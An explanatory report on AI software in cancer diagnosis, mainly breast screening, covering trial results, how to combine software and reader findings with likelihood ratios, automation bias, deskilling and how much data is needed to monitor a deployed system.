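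A report alleged that Sonio Detect, diagnostic software for fetal ultrasound, labelled body parts wrongly, but the report did not describe harm to a patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the software, says the report does not indicate a safety issue. Sinus surgery and fetal ultrasound are a poor basis for estimating how often navigation fails in a lung biopsy.

The evidence for misplaced needles in the lung is much firmer, because Revelo and colleagues imaged the needle outside the nodule in 30 cases. They attribute the misses partly to CT-to-body divergence and partly to the small size of the nodules, and AI may have played no part. To investigate its own misses, a hospital should keep the planning scan, the image with the needle in place and the software version for every procedure. An investigator can then check whether the plan was wrong, the lung had moved or the physician had steered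 to the wrong spot.

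## Weighing the machine's answer against one's own

A clinician and the software may disagree about whether a patient needs a biopsy. The best evidence on combining their findings comes from breast screening, where researchers have compared human readers with and without software in very large groups of women.

### What software adds in trials

Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram first. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, with the software's findings to help them.

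Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Ciurescu and colleagues report that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had not settled whether AI support finds more cancers (p = 0.052).

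Sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens. It rises when screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If screening had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 in the group without AI, and that group had still had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, its sensitivity would have been 78%. Extra detection at screening therefore explains about two thirds of the difference in sensitivity between the groups. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, but this lower rate could be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging but not conclusive.

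NHS Grampian, the Scottish service where the supplier's threshold had once proved far too low, used software differently in the GEMINI evaluation. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the software's output. If the service decided against a recall but the software had raised an alarm, two or three senior readers looked again, this time with the suspicious areas marked. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,345 of 10,889 women had this extra review. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that the usual reading had found.

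Conditions during the evaluation were favourable, because NHS Grampian postponed changes to its X-ray machines and the software left about one mammogram in ten unread. Results from routine use are similar, though. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, cites a German study of 463,094 women in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recall rates were nearly the same. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI came into use, and recalls fell by about a fifth. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the benefit.

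### Combining two findings by hand

A clinician can combine the software's finding with a human reader's by multiplying the odds of cancer by both likelihood ratios:

new odds = old odds × software's likelihood ratio × reader's likelihood ratio

The sensitivities and specificities that Kelly and colleagues measured at five British screening services give these ratios:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
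| Google's software | 0.541 / 0.057 = 9.5 | 0.459 / 0.943 = 0.49 |
| First human reader | 0.437 / 0.048 = 9.1 | 0.563 / 0.952 = 0.59 |

In this study, 1.7% of the women had cancer. An alarm from the software alone raises the probability to 14% (odds of 0.164). If the first reader then sees nothing suspicious, it falls to 9% (odds of 0.097). The reader's disagreement lowers the risk by about a third, but the woman is still five times as likely to have cancer as the average woman in the study.

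The same calculation for 10,000 women gives the first three columns of figures below. The last column allows for errors that the software and the reader share.

| Who raises an alarm | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Probability of cancer | Probability with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 27 | 60% | 31% |
| Only the software | 52 | 533 | 9% | 8% |
| Only the reader | 34 | 445 | 7% | 5% |
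| Neither | 44 | 8,825 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the software's errors are independent of the reader's. Among women with cancer, the software would have to miss tumours equally often whether or not the reader had found them. Among healthy women, it would have to raise false alarms equally often whether or not the reader had raised one. Neither condition is likely to hold, because the software and the reader look at the same image.

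### When both make the same mistakes

Clinicians and machines tend to find or miss the same cancers, because a small tumour hidden in dense tissue is hard for either to detect, while a large, ragged mass is easy.

The last column of the table comes from moving some women between the rows without changing either sensitivity or specificity. If both miss 59 of the 170 cancers instead of 44, both must also find 15 more to keep the sensitivities the same, and each of the two middle rows loses 15. If 98 more healthy women get two false alarms, 98 more must also get none, and each middle row loses 98 healthy women.

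The probability changes most in the first row, dropping from 60% to 31%. This rarely affects the decision, because a service would usually recall these women anyway. But a doctor who multiplied the ratios and told such a patient that she probably had cancer could be badly wrong.

The number of cancers missed by both comes from a real measurement, but the 98 extra false alarms are invented. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 45,602 women at two of the five services. The first reader and Google's software missed the same 34.6% of the 723 cancers.

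In that study, an alarm from the first reader alone was much weaker evidence of cancer than the table suggests. Between them, the software and the reader flagged about 473 cancers. The software flagged about 437 of these, so only 36 were flagged by the reader alone. By the same subtraction, the reader alone flagged about 2,170 healthy women. A woman flagged only by the reader therefore had about a 1.6% chance of having cancer, the same as the average woman in the study. One reason may be that one of the two services sends every woman flagged by either reader to a panel, so its readers can flag doubtful cases freely.

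Two human readers also share errors. Kelly and colleagues compared a pair of human readers with a pair of one human and the software. The mixed pair found 231 cancers that the two humans missed, and missed 40 that the two humans found. Part of this advantage came from flagging more women. In the data of Warren and colleagues, at least one member of the mixed pair flagged 11.8% of healthy women, compared with 8.7% for two humans.

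### When the likelihood ratio is out of date

If the software's specificity falls from 0.943 to 0.90 and its sensitivity stays the same, the likelihood ratio of an alarm drops from 9.5 to 5.4. The probability of cancer after an alarm then falls from 14% to 9%, or from 9% to 5% if the reader sees nothing suspicious. A clinician who still used the published ratio would overestimate the risk by more than half. Such a fall is realistic, since the same software recalled 11% to 12% of women in London before the researchers adjusted its thresholds.

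The ratio for a result without an alarm hardly changes, from 0.49 to 0.51, so a threshold that is too low mainly makes alarms weaker evidence of cancer. A threshold that is too high makes them stronger evidence. If sensitivity fell to 0.40 and specificity rose to 0.98, an alarm would mean a 26% probability of cancer, and clinicians might come to trust the software more just as it began to miss more tumours.

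A hospital can protect itself by calculating the ratios from its own recent patients. Until it has enough cases, clinicians should treat the published ratio of an alarm as a rough guide and watch for sudden changes in the number of alarms.

### How likely must cancer be to justify another test?

A missed cancer can cost a woman her life, so it should count for much more than an unnecessary test. If missing a cancer is r times as bad as testing a healthy woman, a test is worthwhile when the probability of cancer exceeds

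1 / (1 + r)

The limit is about 2% when r = 50 and just under 5% when r = 20. These ratios are only examples, and a screening service has to choose its own. The Swiss researchers set their thresholds using a rule that allowed about 170 false alarms for each additional cancer detected, which corresponds to a limit of 0.6%. At that limit, a service would have to consider recalling women whom neither the reader nor the software had flagged.

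The formula holds only if the test can find the cancer. The table covers cancers diagnosed over 39 months, and many of those were too small to find at the time of the mammogram. Recalling all these women immediately would find far fewer cancers than the table shows, so a clinician needs to estimate the chance that a woman has a cancer the next test can detect.

Each further step is also more burdensome than the one before. A second look at an image takes a minute or less, so even a small suspicion justifies it. Further imaging requires more suspicion, and a biopsy requires still more. In the German study, the share of recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis was 15% without AI and 18% with it, and the share of biopsies that did was 59% without AI and 65% with it. These are averages, and services also recall women whose individual risk is well below these figures.

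A third opinion is worth asking for only if it could change what happens next. Suppose the probability is 3% and the limit is 2%. A third reader with the same accuracy as the first reader in the table would lower the probability to 1.8% by finding nothing, or raise it to 22% by flagging the image, so the result could determine whether the woman needs a further test. If the probability is 9%, a third reader who finds nothing lowers it only to 5%, and she needs the test either way. These figures again assume independent errors, so a third reader who looks at the same image will usually change the probability less.

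### Only the software is alarmed

In the GEMINI evaluation, 11 of the 1,345 women for whom only the software raised an alarm had a cancer that doctors could find straight away. This 0.8% rate is far below the 9% in the table because two readers had already examined each mammogram and the count excluded cancers that appeared later. With a limit of 2%, recalling all these women would have been excessive, but ignoring all the alarms would have missed 11 cancers.

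The second look picked out 55 women, 11 of whom (20%) had cancer. Readers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the alarms, and three of the 11 cancers were among these. Most of the alarms that readers spent longer on were also false, but they recalled a larger share of those women.

De Vries and colleagues recorded why the senior readers dismissed the other 1,290 alarms. In 54% of cases, there was no notable change from earlier mammograms. In 30%, the marked area had benign features, and in 7% it showed calcium in a blood vessel. A few alarms came from surgical scars. The readers made good use of earlier images and the patient's history, which the software did not have.

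A sensible rule is to look at the exact spot the software marked and dismiss the alarm only with a specific explanation for that spot. An unchanged appearance is useful evidence against cancer, but some cancers grow slowly, and arbitration panels in London sometimes overruled alarms that were correct. Nobody yet knows how many of the women in Grampian whose alarms were dismissed had cancer, because the three-year follow-up is not complete.

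The case for a recall is much stronger when the software marks the same area that a colleague was worried about. Four of the 11 additional cancers had already gone to a third reader because the first two disagreed, so in each case one reader had suspected something before the service decided against a recall.

One of the 11 women, Yvonne Cook, had a small grade 2 lobular cancer, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. Her next routine mammogram would have been three years later. An earlier study, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, used the same kind of extra review and found 24 more cancers for 70 more recalls. That is about two unnecessary recalls per extra cancer, compared with four in Grampian.

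### Only the clinician is alarmed

If the software finds nothing, the odds of cancer fall by about half. A clinician who thought there was a 20% chance of cancer should now estimate about 11%, which still justifies a test. If the threshold for testing is 2%, a negative result changes the decision only if the clinician's original estimate was below about 4%.

Radiologists find some cancers that software rates as less suspicious. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes a system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10, with 10 the most suspicious. Of 949 cancers that screening had found, 69 scored below 10. If the service had recalled only women with the top score, it would have missed those 69, or 7%. For 21 of them, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the mammogram.

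The next step depends on why the clinician is worried. If a first reader has only a vague impression of a shadow, the figures from London suggest that most such suspicions are false alarms. Another reader should then look at the image, preferably before seeing the software's result. If the clinician can point to a new mass or has felt a hard lump, the software's failure to flag it is no reason to cancel an ultrasound or biopsy.

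### Both are reassured, but the patient does not fit

Suppose a woman has a new lump that gives her a 10% chance of cancer, and neither the radiologist nor the software finds anything on her mammogram. Given the shared errors in the table, the two negative results have a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.38. This lowers her probability of cancer to 4%, which is still twice the limit in the example.

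This figure is only a guide, because the likelihood ratios come from women attending routine screening. A lump large enough to feel may be easier to see, or dense tissue may hide it from both the clinician and the machine. In either case, two negative readings of one mammogram should not end the investigation.

A third reading of the same mammogram would probably repeat any error the first two shared, so an ultrasound scan is the better choice. If the scan shows something suspicious, or a definite lump has no convincing explanation, a tissue sample can show whether it is cancer. Similarly, if the doctor cannot explain a symptom such as a rapidly growing skin lesion or weight loss, the patient needs another kind of test or a firm date for a new examination.

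### The case is unfamiliar to the system

A likelihood ratio describes how a test performed in the patients researchers studied. If none of them had a particular disease, the ratio for that disease is unknown. The safest choice is then to leave the software's reassuring result out of the calculation, which is the same as multiplying the odds by 1.

Suppose a dermatologist thinks a strange lump has a 10% chance of being cancer, and the software calls it benign. If that answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for ordinary lesions, the calculation gives a probability of about 1%. But if the lump might be a Merkel cell carcinoma and the software has no category for that cancer, the ratio does not apply, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

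The clinician can still take an alarm seriously. The software may be right that a cancer is present but wrong about the type, as when it calls a Merkel cell carcinoma a basal cell carcinoma, and checking an alarm is usually safer than ignoring it. Giving alarms more weight than reassurances makes sense because a missed cancer does more harm than an extra test, though it would lead to too many tests if clinicians regarded half their patients as unfamiliar cases.

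The clinician's own judgement may also be less reliable for a rare disease, so a third opinion should come from someone who has seen the disease before, such as an expert pathologist or a doctor at a specialist centre. When a sample is easy to take, as it is from the skin, doing a biopsy may be better than waiting for that opinion. A biopsy of a nodule deep in the lung carries more risk and the needle may miss, so the probability of cancer should be higher before anyone tries it.

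### Letting a rule choose who decides

A service can use past cases to work out when the software is more reliable and when the clinician is, instead of judging each disagreement separately. Researchers call this learned deferral. It requires the software's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis for every past case. The developer divides the scores into bands and, in each band, compares the harm from the software's errors with the harm from the clinician's. A new patient's score then determines whether the software or the clinician makes the decision.

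The invented figures below cover 10,000 women. A missed cancer counts as 50 points and a false alarm as 1:

| Score | Women with cancer | Software's errors | Clinician's errors | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (9,000 women) | 9 | 9 missed, no false alarms: 450 points | 6 missed, 200 false alarms: 500 points | Software |
| Middle (900 women) | 21 | 13 missed, 100 false alarms: 750 points | 9 missed, 90 false alarms: 540 points | Clinician |
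| High (100 women) | 40 | None missed, 60 false alarms: 60 points | 6 missed, 25 false alarms: 325 points | Software |

The software would dismiss the mammograms with low scores and recall the women with high scores, and the clinician would read the 900 mammograms in between. But if a missed cancer counted as 100 points, the total penalty for the low band would be 900 points with the software and 800 with the clinician, so the clinician should read those mammograms too. The rule can assign mammograms badly if the penalties are poorly chosen.

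*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simpler version called decision referral, in which the software handles the mammograms it can classify with high certainty and refers the rest to a radiologist. Most of the researchers worked for Vara, whose system was later used in the German screening programme. The software supported radiologists there, so the good German results do not show that it can safely decide without them.

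CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, learns from past cases when to rely on the software and when to defer to a clinician. A later system that grades liver scarring from CT scans uses a similar idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that it reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at recognising advanced scarring, and the software was better at recognising early scarring. The system's accuracy, measured on a scale similar to AUC, was 0.92 at first and 0.86 to 0.87 on outside data. The test shows that deferral can work when human and machine errors differ, though it did not involve cancer.

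A learned rule can go out of date just as a threshold can. If an upgrade of the X-ray software lowers every score slightly, some women move from the middle band to the low band, and a human no longer reads their X-rays. An unfamiliar cancer can also get a very low score. A deferral rule therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar cases. The hospital also has to retest the rule whenever it would retest the threshold.

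### Low-risk cases without a radiologist

One argument for letting software dismiss some mammograms without a human reader is that readers so rarely find anything in them. In the Norwegian sample, 73% of the healthy women scored 7 or less, but only 26 (2.7%) of the 949 cancers found at screening did. The low-scoring group also had 109 interval cancers, but the radiologists had not recalled those women either.

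Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a newer Norwegian study with a similar result. If software had read 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms first and sent only those with high scores to human readers, people would have read about 70% fewer scans, and the service would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. A Swedish study from 2020, described in *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, had already proposed a "no radiologist" stream for women with low scores.

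This argument is serious because radiologists' time is limited. In a programme that screened 100,000 women and found 600 cancers, reading the low-scoring 70% of mammograms twice, at 59 seconds a reading, would take about 2,300 hours and find 16 cancers, or one every 140 hours. The second looks in Grampian took at most about five hours of readers' time per extra cancer, even if three people took part each time. Moving some hours from low-scoring mammograms to disputed ones could therefore find more cancers overall.

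In the prospective Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, reading by software alone led to the detection of 98% as many cancers as reading by two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 93% to 104%, according to Ciurescu and colleagues. But the software replaced only the first reading, and radiologists still discussed the flagged women before deciding whether to recall them.

The main objection is that these results hold only while the software's threshold remains suitable. Without a human reader, the women whose tumours the software missed on the Swiss programme's Philips machine would have received a normal result. Checking a random 5% of the dismissed mammograms would give little warning. In the example above, that sample would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 16 cancers, so the number of misses could double without anyone noticing for years.

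Keeping one human reader avoids much of this danger and still saves a lot of work. In the MASAI trial, reading fell by 44% even though a radiologist looked at every mammogram. De Vries and colleagues simulated a similar arrangement, where the software replaced the second reader only if it agreed with the first that no recall was needed. Reading fell by 37%, and the service would still have found every cancer that two human readers had found. For programmes that already have radiologists, keeping one reader is the better choice for now, because removing the last reader adds a risk that nobody has measured over several screening rounds.

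In a region with too few radiologists to screen at all, software that misses some cancers may be better than no screening, provided someone can examine and treat the women it flags. But the region's patients and imaging machines may be unlike those in the training data, and it may have few confirmed cases for setting a threshold, so it would need a local test even more than Sweden or Scotland did.

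## Guarding against too much and too little reliance

Rules for weighing a machine's answer against one's own help only if clinicians follow them. Clinicians sometimes accept a wrong answer that their own evidence contradicts, which is automation bias, and sometimes dismiss a correct one. Five radiology societies call the second tendency algorithmic aversion in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024). Either can delay a cancer diagnosis, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, hospital staff who are only warned not to trust the software may also dismiss more of its correct alarms.

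### Following a wrong answer

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a grade for each one, but the product did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

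| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The table does not include unaided reading, so some of the gap between its two columns may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that experienced radiologists can be misled, but it does not measure how often this happens in a clinic.

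When software misses a tumour, the reader sees an unmarked image. Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied this in *Automation bias in action* with ten NHS screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI marks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. On cancers the software missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also gave these cancers less visual attention.

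False alarms did less damage. The same readers kept good specificity when the software marked something harmless, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms misled inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. Experience may therefore protect readers better against false alarms than against missing alarms. But Taib's study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many software errors.

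The harm depends on how often the software misses cancers. Suppose it misses 10 of every 100. If readers' sensitivity for those 10 falls from 71% to 39%, they miss about three more cancers. The software is still worth using if it helps them find more than three extra cancers among the other 90. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening found more cancers with AI support than without it, which suggests that the overall effect can be good.

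For an unfamiliar cancer, the balance can be very different. If the software missed 80 of every 100 cases of a rare tumour, the same fall in sensitivity would mean about 26 more missed diagnoses. Even perfect help with the other 20 cases could not offset that loss.

### Wrong advice from a language model

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 radiology residents assessed 15 written breast cases. ChatGPT generated the cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each case came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk". The researchers randomly assigned residents one of two questionnaires, and a case with a correct estimate in one had a wrong estimate in the other.

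Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. For malignant cases alone, the figures were 92% and 48%. The more senior residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, did about equally well with correct and wrong estimates (90.7% and 89.3%).

The junior residents were less confident in the wrong estimates than in the correct ones (a median of 3 versus 4 on a scale of 1 to 5), yet they often followed the wrong ones. The senior residents may have found the errors easy to spot, because each wrong estimate differed from the correct one by at least 33 percentage points. The cases also described the findings in words, so the residents did not have to find a tumour in an image.

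Doctors can also defer too much to people. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The wrong advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A second human opinion is therefore more useful if the colleague gives it before hearing the first opinion.

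### Overruling a correct alarm

If a clinician wrongly dismisses an alarm, the mistake may not be discovered until the cancer is found years later. Warren and colleagues could count such cases because they had 39 months of follow-up. In their study, 22 readers worked in pairs as arbitration panels and decided 8,732 cases. When Google's software had replaced the second reader, the panels looked at the current and earlier mammograms before seeing the first reader's opinion and the software's marks.

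The panels overruled the software's alarms for 2,307 women without cancer and 93 women with cancer. They were right in 96% of these decisions and spared many healthy women unnecessary tests. But arbitration also removed most of the software's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged about a third of the interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round. After arbitration, 8% of these cancers remained marked for recall, compared with 6% when two humans had done the first readings.

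Calling all 93 decisions mistakes would be unfair, because the panels did not know who would later develop a visible tumour. Only 13 of the cancers were detected at the original screening, while 28 were interval cancers and 52 were detected at the next round. The Swiss re-examination found that many interval cancers cannot be seen on the earlier mammogram, even in hindsight.

The software had also marked the wrong place in many of the images. Specialists had recorded the position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women:

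| Where the software's marks were | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer only | 24 |
| On the cancer and elsewhere | 20 |
| On one cancer but not on another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

For the 36 women in the last row, the panel may have been right that the marked spot was harmless. Recalling these women might still have led to the diagnosis, but only if further tests had looked beyond that spot. The clearest missed opportunities were among the 24 women in the first row, though even for them, "on the cancer" may mean that the mark was where a tumour became visible later.

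Wrong marks probably made the correct ones easier to dismiss. The software placed an average of 1.27 wrong marks per woman on the mammograms of the 93 women, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. It also displayed its marks without scores, so a strong alarm looked the same as a borderline one.

Earlier mammograms may also have influenced the panels. About three quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the women whose cases the panels decided with the software's help. A panel had some reason to consider a marked area harmless if it had not changed since the last screening, and the readers knew that the software did not use earlier images. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 21 readers said the software was unreliable when earlier images were available, and 12 said it marked too many calcifications. Fifteen said they "somewhat trusted" it.

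Xi and Golden conclude that researchers should work on building trust among experts and explaining the software's results. More trust alone would be a poor remedy, since panels would also recall more of the 2,307 healthy women. More accurate marks would help readers judge which alarms to trust. O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London, quotes Fiona Gilbert, one of the researchers, as saying that the findings will inform EDITH, a British trial of several AI tools at 30 sites. EDITH will need a policy for when the software raises an alarm but the human reader sees no cancer.

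Doctors may also fail to benefit from a language model's correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Their median score was 74% with ordinary reference sources and 76% with access to GPT-4 as well, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the physicians might have written poor prompts, stuck with their first diagnosis or rejected correct suggestions, but they did not test these explanations. The trial had only six cases, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap may be different today.

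### Does unaided skill fade?

Deskilling is the loss of unaided skill after regular work with machine assistance. It matters even if the software is accurate, because the software can break down or reject an image, and a patient may have a disease it was not built for.

The main evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

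The main objection is that the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so the patients or something else at the centres may have changed between the two periods. When the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after AI came into use, but they could not adjust for factors they had not recorded. A comparison group of doctors who never received the software would have shown whether detection fell for another reason.

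A Norwegian study did not find the same effect. In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

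| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance differed significantly between the first and last phases, so the study found neither lost skill nor lasting learning. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. The decline in Poland may therefore have come from a habit that disappears once doctors stop using the software. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors, who did not benefit from the software, may have paid it little attention and so never formed the habit.

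The Norwegian result does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, it is statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced group had also gained well over a year of practice, which could hide some loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that unaided detection did not decline after AI came into use.

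A small loss of unaided skill might be acceptable if the software finds enough extra adenomas. In one randomised trial, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic with both that gain and the loss seen in Poland would find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than about 30% of procedures. But the gain may be much smaller in ordinary practice. Pedersen and colleagues cite studies in which AI did not help experienced doctors, and for them nothing would offset even a small loss of skill.

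### Recording one's own reading first

If a reader records a finding before seeing the software's answer, the software's failure to mark a cancer cannot influence that reading. NHS Grampian's GEMINI evaluation worked this way. The software's alarms could only prompt an extra look afterwards, so the software could not have caused the service to miss any cancer that the usual reading found.

Asking clinicians to write down their own opinion before they see the software's output takes more time than letting software replace a reader. It could also lead them to rely too little on the software if they defend what they have already written. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that doctors list possible diagnoses before consulting a system, but gives no trial evidence that this improves diagnosis. The panels in the study by Warren and colleagues looked at the images before the software's marks,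 but the researchers did not test the reverse order.

A hospital can limit both risks by letting the software add a suspicion, which the reader must then check, but not remove one. The reader can still see the software's score after committing to a finding, when it could help distinguish strong alarms from borderline ones. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each mark.

### Showing uncertainty and marking the image

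Dratsch also recommends showing the probability of each output, according to RSNA. But the junior residents in the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues saw a percentage for every case, and the wrong percentages misled them. A probability is useful only if it shows less certainty when the software is likely to be wrong, and ordinary classifiers can give very high probabilities when the patient has a disease that was absent from their training data.

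Marks on an image can direct a reader's attention to the right place. Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Hall (2025) reports a 4% higher AUC with AI, but no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This focus is efficient if the mark is correct, but risky if the cancer is elsewhere.

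A mark at least gives the reader something to check. Explanations that software produces after making a prediction can be less helpful. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that they may increase trust without helping readers tell correct answers from wrong ones.

### Practice with the machine's mistakes

The readers in the arbitration study watched a ten-minute video and worked through 100 practice cases that showed both the software's decision and the correct answer. They still overruled the 93 correct alarms. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the practice helped.

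More general training did not prevent errors in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues of language-model advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received advice with serious errors in half of its written cases, and it reasoned less accurately than the group that received the model's unaltered advice. This trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without eliminating it.

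Staff may learn more from practising on the mistakes of their hospital's own software than from a general course. A silent test supplies suitable cases, including tumours that the software missed and tumours that it found but the human readers missed. Staff should see both kinds, because practising only on the software's mistakes might teach them to ignore it. They also need to find out what happened to real patients, because a reader who dismisses an alarm at screening may never hear that the woman had cancer. Warren and colleagues suggested this kind of feedback but did not test it.

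### Keeping up unaided work

Regular work without AI might preserve doctors' skill, but occasional unaided cases may not be enough, at least while doctors keep switching between working with and without AI. In the Polish study, doctors still performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after its introduction, yet their detection rate fell.

Hospitals can also use unaided work to measure doctors' skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes regular checks of performance without AI, but notes that nobody knows how often to do them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period. The Polish doctors averaged only 42 each in the first three months, so such a check could reveal a decline in a large group but not in one doctor. Cancers are much rarer in breast screening than adenomas are in colonoscopy,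 so testing readers on stored mammograms with confirmed diagnoses would be more practical there.

### What nobody has tested on unfamiliar cancers

None of these studies tested a safeguard on cancers missing from the software's training data. The most promising safeguard is for clinicians to record their own reading before seeing the software's, because this does not depend on the software recognising the disease. It fails if the clinician does not recognise the disease either and writes "benign". Practice cases cannot prepare staff for a cancer that nobody has described yet, but they can teach staff to check whether the software can identify the disease they suspect.

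Hospitals could test fairly cheaply whether readers do better when they record their finding before or after seeing the software's answer. They could mix confirmed rare cancers from their archives with ordinary cases, randomly assign readers to one order or the other, and count both missed cancers and wrongly dismissed alarms. If the effect were as large as the fall from 71% to 39% that Taib and colleagues measured, about 35 independent readings of rare cancers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Readings of the same case are not independent, so the test would need more readings than that, and probably cases from several hospitals.

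## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing a system

A system that passed its local test can get worse at any time afterwards. False alarms show up quickly because every healthy patient adds evidence on the day of the scan, but missed cancers are rare and may stay hidden for years. Until those cancers are found, staff have to rely on indirect signs and decide how much action the signs justify.

### How many cases it takes to see a change

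Suppose a hospital compares a rate before and after some date. By convention, statisticians accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (two-sided significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (power). Each period then needs roughly this many cases:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which follows from the two conventions.

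If the recall rate rises from 4% to 11%, about the gap between the human readers and Google's software at the first London service, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1363 / 0.0049, or about 220 women. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 8, it gives 7.85 × 0.0139 / 0.000004, or about 27,000. The second number is much larger because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, and that difference is 35 times smaller.

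The London service screened 1,358 women in about two weeks. At that pace, it would screen 220 women in two or three days and 27,000 in about nine months. Over those nine months, it would miss cancer in about 54 women whose cancers screening would previously have found.

The same formula gives these figures for other changes:

| Change | Cases needed in each period | Further wait |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate rises from 4% to 11% | 220 women | None |
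| Software and readers disagree on 8% of examinations, not 3% | 320 examinations | None |
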